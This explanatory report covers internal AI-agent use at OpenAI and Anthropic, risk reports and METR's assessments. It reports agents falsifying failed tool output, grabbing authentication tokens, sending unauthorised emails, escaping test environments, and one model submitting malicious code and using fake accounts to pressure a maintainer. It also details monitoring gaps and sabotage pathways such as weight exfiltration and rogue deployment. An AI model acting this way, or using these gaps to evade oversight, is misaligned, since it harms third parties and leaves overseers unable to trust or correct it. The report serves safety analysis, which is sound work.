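- Companies should give cleared staff and relevant government agencies documents on a system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before internal deployment.
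- Companies and governments should prepare joint emergency plans in case the other measures fail.

Layering several imperfect safeguards is meant to let one catch what another misses, but this works only if they fail for different reasons. If the same misaligned model has written the tests, reviewed the code and summarised the results for the board, all three safeguards may miss the same problem.

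### METR on testing before release

In January 2025, three months before Apollo's report, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised concentrating safety tests in the period just before release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, whereas carmakers can leave crash tests until just before sale because a car mainly endangers the people who use it. Outsiders may steal the model's weights, employees may misuse it in secret, or the model may pursue unintended aims, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone deploys them.

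The risk of theft begins earliest and is the hardest to end. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop staff from misusing it by ending internal use, but thieves can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It still considered tests before release necessary, since they can prevent a good deal of harm by customers.

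If internal use is dangerous, delaying a public release may make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warns against such delays unless a company also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise, the company could keep using the model to build a better one while outsiders have less chance to learn what the current model can do.

### Six recommendations

These proposals overlap, and together they amount to six recommendations for how a company should use a model when it can't be sure the model is safe. Accurate feedback isn't one of them because it is a way of making the model safe.

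1. Assess the model before internal use. Otherwise a company may discover a dangerous ability, or a tendency to deceive, only after giving agents real permissions. The cost is a delay with every new model, just when it would be most useful. A company that finished a model every eight weeks and tested each for two would be without its newest model a quarter of the time. To apply this recommendation, a company has to complete tests for dangerous capabilities and scheming before it puts the model to work in its research, and be willing to hold the model back if the results are bad. A small group can use the model earlier, since METR's minimum is testing before widespread internal use.

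2. Limit permissions. This reduces the harm that a misaligned agent can do, and the harm that an employee can do with an obedient one. It slows everyday work, partly because people have to do some steps themselves. A company applies it by following the principle of least privilege for both agents and staff, and by enforcing the limits in software. Telling an agent to stay out of a folder isn't enough, since a misaligned agent can ignore the instruction. Agents that work on their successors' training code or on the monitoring system need the tightest limits, and a person should approve their changes.

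3. Monitor agents. Without monitoring, sabotage or a rogue deployment could continue for months, and nobody would have the evidence to justify a pause. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, apparently with little monitoring. The cost is computing power and investigators' time, plus waiting if a reviewer has to approve an action first. Review after the fact hardly slows research, but it can't bring back stolen weights. A company applies this recommendation if its monitoring covers all its agents, including those in training, and people follow up the alerts.

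4. Give a named body the power to stop. Staff may see a warning and still carry on because everyone has a deadline and nobody has the job of calling a halt. Apollo's board and team are meant to enforce the company's policies, which they can hardly do unless they can suspend a model's use. Such a body costs little until it acts, but then it could leave expensive chips idle and let a competitor get ahead. The company should say who belongs to the body and what would trigger a pause, and allow it to stop internal use and training without the consent of the managers whose projects it interrupts. A committee that only gives advice doesn't count.

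5. Admit outside checkers. A company under commercial pressure may judge its own safeguards too kindly, and its leaders can't be relied on to report their own misuse of power. METR wants independent experts to scrutinise companies' safety measures, though it does this kind of work itself and so has an interest in the recommendation. Checkers take up staff time, may delay a model's use, and are another route by which secrets could leak. A company applies it if people it doesn't control can examine its most capable internal models, the permissions of its agents and its monitoring records, and can report their conclusions without its approval. Letting outsiders test only the public version of a model falls short of this.

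6. Disclose to government and public. Secrecy would allow a company to gain great power unnoticed, and leave governments unprepared for an emergency. Writing the reports takes little time away from research. The greater cost is that disclosure can help competitors and attackers, which is why METR accepts that companies must keep some details secret and Apollo would reserve the most sensitive ones for selected recipients. In most of the more than 20 legal texts that Stix and colleagues examined, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use, but a company can also disclose voluntarily. It applies this recommendation if it tells the government about a model's capabilities and safeguards before internal deployment, reports serious incidents, and publishes enough for outsiders to know that the model exists and what risks it poses. It also has to protect employees who reveal that the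 company has broken its own policies. A report that first appears when the model goes on sale comes too late.

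## How much of OpenAI's research its agents do

By October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for almost six hours for every hour that its researchers worked, but without help they finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI published both figures voluntarily, and in September it argued that AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This partly provides the disclosure that Apollo and METR recommended, but the figures cover only how much work the agents do, not which permissions they have.

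### Coding agents in 2025

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, and early versions handled fairly short jobs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Codex Team*, two of its developers described an agent that worked alone for up to 30 minutes and turned a short task description into a pull request, a proposed code change that someone can review before merging it. By September, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI ships GPT-5 Codex model as coding agent usage grows 10x* (2025), a summary of an interview with one of the developers, Codex was catching bugs across OpenAI's own code and the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

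About 40% of OpenAI's employees used Codex in August 2025, compared with nearly 98% by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, which warned that every number came from OpenAI, the company that sells Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the underlying data for OpenAI in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that engineers switched first. In January 2026, engineers did more than half of their AI work through Codex, while lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. By June, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, as in November 2025.

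One team went much further than the rest. In late 2025 it started building an internal application under a rule that nobody could write code by hand. Five months later, its agents had produced over a million lines in more than 1,500 pull requests, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, an engineer on the team describes a task, Codex writes the code and reviews its own changes, and other agents review them until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. People may look at the result but don't have to.

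In April 2025, Stix and colleagues doubted that human review of agents' code would last, and on this team it lasted less than a year. The application was neither a model nor a monitor, so a bad change could probably do only limited harm. Skipping human review of training code would be much riskier, especially if the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote it.

### The research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced goals of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents at the time were far from meeting the first goal. Around the end of 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a new coding model, did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its risk ratings.

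OpenAI declared the first goal met in September 2026. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the automated researcher of 2028 would set its own research questions and need less supervision. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result. The definition also includes no success rate or limit on human direction, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

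OpenAI's reasons for wanting an automated researcher resemble Karnofsky's plan for Magma, in that the same system could work on alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. But the company admits it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems. Kahn found this argument circular, because it means building more powerful AI to deal with the dangers of powerful AI. Pachocki also wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

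### Three agent-workdays for each human one

The best-known figure in the September report is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each eight-hour human day came with

3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours

of agent time. That is about the same as one agent running round the clock for each person. In practice the hours overlap, and six agents that each run for about four hours in the same afternoon would give the same total. As recently as May, the agents' combined running time had been below that of human labour.

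Not all of that time is work in the ordinary sense. In their June analysis, Johnston and colleagues counted an agent as active during any gap of up to 30 minutes between its responses. They left out longer gaps because the agent was usually waiting for its user. If OpenAI used the same rule in September, an agent that waited 20 minutes for a test to finish was counted as working for those 20 minutes. People also wait for tests during their workdays, but six agents waiting at once would add six times as much time as one person waiting.

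Agent use also varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Spending within the research organisation was just as uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

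The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Its researchers have no usage limits and pay nothing for agents, so they have little reason to stop an agent from doing work of little value. That makes $600 of use a day weak evidence of $600 worth of help. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in impressive totals. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* repeats the 3.1 figure in an argument that customers will spend more on AI as it becomes more capable.

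The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than running time. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, even though the company had restricted some of its training in July. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew a great deal over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. At that rate, spending would have nearly doubled between January and August 2026 (3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9), and researchers with nearly twice the budget could run many more experiments even without agents.

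### What researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by phase of research, using Epoch AI's scheme. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

That small share is somewhat reassuring, and it fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But tokens are a poor measure of influence. An agent might need thousands of lines to write a data filter and only a paragraph to suggest the next experiment, and the paragraph could matter more. If agents began to shape the research agenda through short suggestions that busy people accepted, the planning share would barely change.

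The change is more visible in how researchers get technical help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Relying less on colleagues for help removes a bottleneck, but it probably also means that fewer people see what goes wrong in the research infrastructure. Agents that repair it may also need fairly wide permissions.

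### Which tasks agents finish

For the September report, OpenAI drew a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026 and had an AI agent estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the other agent's attempt succeeded. The analysis left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

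The November report uses an updated method and focuses on how often agents succeed without any intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents would still need a good deal of supervision on these longer tasks, though their success rate nearly tripled in seven months.

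The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. One likely reason is that a fault in a training log is often easy to recognise, while serving code has to be both correct and very fast.

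OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure ability alone. An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks and never improve at either. If researchers hand over only serving tasks, the overall success rate is 25%. If they later make monitoring 39% of what they hand over, the rate becomes

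0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%.

That is nearly all of the reported rise, without any improvement in the agents. The actual shift was probably much smaller, but monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably between January and August. Researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which can hide progress.

If an agent fakes a result well enough to fool the judge, the attempt counts as a success, so reward hacking would tend to raise the published success rate. This matters for takeover scenarios because a capable agent that had learned to make bad work look good might score very well.

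### How fast use is growing

Between August and October, the agents' running time rose from 3.1 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The October figure is 45.6 hours, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. At the average day's peak, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. The median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000, up 105%.

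In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson estimated the recent pace from the same kind of spending data. The analysis uses breakpoint fits, which look for dates when the growth rate changed and estimate a separate rate for each period between them. Because use grew slowly at first and then much faster, a single rate for the whole year would understate the latest growth. But the latest period is short, so the monthly doubling describes only a few recent months and is a shaky basis for a forecast.

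OpenAI's later figures roughly agree with the estimate. The median rose from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, doubling twice in about two months. The last increase was slower, at 62% a month, or a doubling about every six weeks. At the 90th percentile, use was still doubling about once a month.

Median spending, however, quadrupled while average running time rose by only 84%. Comparing a median with an average is imprecise, but an hour of agent time seems to have become considerably more expensive. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's explanations for the rise in spending include greater activity, a switch to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. Treating the monthly doubling in spending as a doubling of the agent workforce would therefore overestimate how fast that workforce is growing.

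In Cotra's story, Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of its AI. At 5.7 agent-workdays each, a thousand OpenAI researchers would have about 1,900 agents running at any moment. That is far fewer than Magma runs, and OpenAI's agents work in many separate sessions that people started for their own purposes. But the difference is one of scale, and a company can close it by buying more chips and letting each researcher's agents start more agents.

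### From running time to research

These figures don't measure how much more research OpenAI gets done. The venture capitalist Tunguz compared the 3.1 agent-workdays to paying for a second and third shift in a factory where half of the night's output is scrap. If a researcher runs five agents on the same problem and keeps one result, all five count towards running time, and checking the other four takes up part of the researcher's day.

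In a survey in the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, which gives a rough idea of how much the agents are worth to their users. The median answer was either 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount figure means that six people with agents would do as well as ten without them, so each person with agents would be worth 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67 people without them.

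On that reading, the agents add about two thirds of a person's work for each researcher while running for 5.7 workdays. An hour of agent time would then add about 12% as much work as an hour of human time (0.67 ÷ 5.7). This calculation is crude because it assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size and relies on answers to a hypothetical question. Still, a gain of about two thirds is large for any research tool, though far smaller than the running time might suggest.

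Epoch AI tried to measure output directly, using the public code of Codex. It took the changes that 41 core contributors had merged since April 2025 and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each one without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days produced changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of unassisted work, up from 2% a year earlier. On about three quarters of the days, the estimate was under 12 hours, which a hard-working person could still manage in a day without AI.

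The models' estimates are rough, since on a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built some things differently and skipped others that weren't worth doing by hand. The analysis covers software engineering on one product, which is probably easier to speed up than research with unclear goals.

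### What people still do

OpenAI describes people as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). The interviews in the November report support this for the recent past. Researchers complained about their agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release around the start of September. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

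People also still choose what they work on. Between January and September, researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of an attack by its agents in July. The measure is only a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, and OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown of its agents' work between safety and making models more capable.

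Human involvement slows these agents, and OpenAI expects such bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind the growth in code and experiments. But human involvement also gives people a chance to notice problems, because a researcher who steps in halfway through a long task can see what the agent is doing and correct it. As agents succeed more often without help, researchers will have fewer practical reasons to check their work, and OpenAI will depend more on its monitoring to catch an agent that has pursued the wrong aim.

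## Anthropic's internal use of Claude and its risk reports

OpenAI has mostly published measurements of how much its agents do. Anthropic has published some measurements too, along with a series of long reports arguing that its internal use of its Claude models is very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports.

### How much of the work Claude does

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews, and analysed records of how staff used Claude Code, its coding agent. *Anthropic Study* (2025) reports that staff used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. They thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Claude Code took about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier. Most people still worked back and forth with it, and thought they could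 fully delegate only 0–20% of their work.

About 27% of the work done with Claude was work that nobody would have done otherwise, such as exploratory projects. If Claude was involved in 59% of all work, then about 16% of all work (0.27 × 0.59) was extra. Much of it was probably useful, but people had previously judged it not worth their time. The productivity figures are also the staff's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

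By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research may have sped up less, because writing code is only part of the work. If a researcher used to spend half of each day writing code and can now write the same code in an eighth of the time, a day's work would take 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ≈ 0.56 of a day, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The true gain could be lower, because AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, or higher if Claude also speeds up the researcher's other work.

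METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's AI development has sped up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

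The estimate is rough. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers rather than open-ended research. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's scenario depends on this feedback loop, which seems to have started at Anthropic while people are still heavily involved.

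### The harms considered for Claude Opus 4.6

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report on sabotage by its own models, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the models of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Holden Karnofsky, one of the four authors, had written about Magma's options three years earlier.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a detailed example of such an argument. Opus 4.6 was then the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most, for work that included coding, generating data and training other models. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access, on its own initiative, to exploit or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The definition includes innocent mistakes at critical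 moments but excludes deliberate harm by people, so the report doesn't address Apollo's worry that a few insiders could use an obedient model to gain power.

Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm. For each, it rates how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent lack of bad aims and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Pathway | Acts required | Reassurance from the model's aims | Reassurance from monitoring |
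|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing safety research badly, a little at a time | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding security holes in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying its weights to an outside server and operating there | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
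| Running a lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing the decisions of a major government | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Rogue deployment is the pathway closest to the 2022 scenario, and by Anthropic's own ratings it has the weakest grounds for reassurance. Every other pathway has either one strong source of reassurance or at least two moderate ones. For rogue deployment, the only moderate source is the model's apparent lack of a motive. Anthropic says staff might also notice if somebody else were using their scarce chips, but it rates this reassurance as weak. It acknowledges that a single successful rogue deployment could have serious consequences.

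### The evidence about the model's aims

Anthropic first argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to differ dramatically from Opus 4.5, which was similar in training and ability. Many people had used Opus 4.5, some of them for high-stakes work, and neither the company nor outside researchers had seen signs that it was pursuing hidden aims. This reasoning fails for a model patient enough to do nothing suspicious for months, and Cotra expected heavy penalties to select for such models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model would become so patient without earlier failures that exposed it.

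The company also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It gave Opus 4.5 the code of each RL environment and asked for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a highly worrying incentive. The grader failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This check relies on one Claude model's assessment of the training of another.

Anthropic then tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, examined its internal activity, and watched how it behaved when staff tried it out. It found no dangerous aim that the model pursued consistently across situations, but the model was sometimes too eager, and on difficult tasks it sometimes falsified the output of a tool that had failed. Anthropic interpreted this as a drive to complete assigned tasks, with no deeper aim behind it. This is reasonable, but a falsified result can mislead researchers whatever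 the motive.

A model with hidden aims might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, so Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable of hiding such aims. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must secretly complete a side task while appearing to do only its main task, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. A plan that needed three independent acts of sabotage to succeed would therefore work less than 1% of the time (0.18³ ≈ 0.006), but one that needed a single success would work nearly one time in five. Anthropic tried to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but had no confidence in the results. This gap is significant because three of the eight pathways require only a few acts.

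Anthropic had tested whether its audits could catch a misaligned model by running them on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 quirks planted in an older model. One of the three it missed was a form of passive underperformance in research, which is the first harm in the table. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent found all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, but nobody had trained those models to conceal it.

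The last part of the argument is that a complicated plot would have to show up in writing. Without writing out its reasoning, Opus 4.6 could solve only about half of maths problems that take a person roughly three minutes. To cooperate, copies would also have to pass their plans through code, messages or other plain text. Anthropic therefore expected them to struggle to coordinate unnoticed, unlike the copies in Cotra's scenario. That expectation depends on people or monitors reading the text.

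### What monitoring and permissions add

For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor based on Opus 4.5 reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. The supervisor also looked at the agent's earlier actions in the same session, so it saw more actions than it sampled. If it sampled 10% of actions at random, a session of 20 actions had about an 88% chance of at least one review (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88), but a harmful act at the very end of a session had only a 10% chance of being reviewed. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, and another Claude model filtered out common false alarms.

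This review happened after the fact, whereas people reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases. People were less careful about approving individual commands. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands people saw were harmless. Most users had Claude Code's edits approved automatically.

Anthropic expected to give Opus 4.6 no more access than a single employee has unless it added further safeguards. Limits on outgoing network traffic made the model's weights harder to copy elsewhere. Only some autonomous agents ran in sandboxes. Staff occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools.

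Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It called its safeguards relatively modest and considered them sufficient only because the model probably had no dangerous aims and wasn't very good at subtle sabotage. It also listed developments that would undermine this argument, such as a SHADE-Arena score above 60% or an important safety research function whose work no human expert routinely checked. The limits on the model's abilities are the least durable part of the argument, because Anthropic thought near-future models could well cross its threshold for automating AI research.

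### Agents that went beyond their tasks

When staff tried out Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic saw it aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and systems. In rare cases, the model also sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce this behaviour in programming, but instructions to the model made no difference when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would.

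Anthropic has since disclosed more serious incidents, in which its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Another incident happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

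When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they improved.

The institute ran its test outside Anthropic, so it provides little direct evidence about Claude's everyday work for the company's staff. But it weakens Anthropic's February argument that overeagerness and the aggressive pursuit of users' goals were unlikely to contribute to any of its eight pathways. An agent that attacks a stranger's project to complete an exercise could do serious damage even if its only aim is to finish the task.

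Anthropic has also made mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems disclosed in August 2026, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or limits on their permissions. The argument for safe internal use relies on each of these safeguards to make up for gaps in the other. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

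### What changed in the later reports

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". Anthropic repeated this rating in the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating remained "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

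The August report also covers an internal model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An assessment done at release would therefore not have covered it.

In its argument, Anthropic now also separates known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed, and reversible harm from irreversible harm. It considers a model very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company therefore still relies mainly on its belief that Claude has no such misalignment, and much less on its ability to contain a model that does.

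Anthropic assesses the automation of its research as a separate risk, and its conclusions about this risk have been more controversial. Its February report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section and found that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

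By August, Anthropic was telling the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

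METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research, a decision Mowshowitz disputed. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so the decision depends on the company's judgment of its own research.

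### Anthropic and the six recommendations

**Assessment before internal use.** Anthropic made its February conclusion conditional on auditing any new model's alignment before wide use, inside or outside the company. It allows small-scale use earlier if people oversee or monitor anything that could affect the real world. The August report describes a review process before internal deployment. METR has confirmed that serious analysis underlies the reports. But it published its reviews after staff had started using the models, so the reviews don't establish that Anthropic would hold a model back.

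**Limited permissions.** Anthropic describes sandboxes, network limits and protections for its model weights. It also disclosed the unrestricted agents, which are the clearest evidence that these limits have exceptions. Outsiders have published much less about which permissions Anthropic's agents have.

In February, Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use of Claude and that it hadn't tested the system end to end. The August report also describes monitoring during training and evaluations. In early 2026, an outside tester found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and the company fixed some of them.

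Anthropic has an internal Stress-Testing Team that receives unredacted reports and comments on the redactions, but reviewing reports doesn't by itself give the team power to halt a model's use. The company wrote that a handful of clear sabotage attempts "could" lead it to remove a model from key deployments, which is weaker than a commitment to do so. METR's published findings don't establish that anyone could stop internal use against the wishes of the managers whose work would be interrupted.

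Anthropic does best on outside review. METR reviewed the pilot report and an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report, publicly criticised the February risk report, and included Anthropic in its early 2026 assessment of four companies. For the November assessment, however, METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

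Anthropic publishes its risk reports, and it revealed in them that Model 2 exists. But the Opus 4.6 report came out shortly after the model's public launch, when staff were already using it heavily. Anthropic also told the public more firmly than it told METR in private that the speed of its research had not doubled.

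## METR's 2026 assessment of agents inside four companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have mostly assessed the company's own arguments. In February 2026, METR began its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the agents these companies used internally could start a rogue deployment, and how hard that deployment would be to stop. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Four years earlier, Cotra had invented the fictional company Magma, which the companies in the assessment had begun to resemble.

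### Access and editorial terms

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it, and how fast their research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then wrote the public report. Each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

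The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their METR review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

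The companies still controlled much of the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also have withdrawn before approving its information, without the public knowing it had taken part. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the verdict.

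METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Tests of a model can provide evidence about its means and motive, but opportunity also depends on the company's security.

### What the agents could do

METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

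The agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

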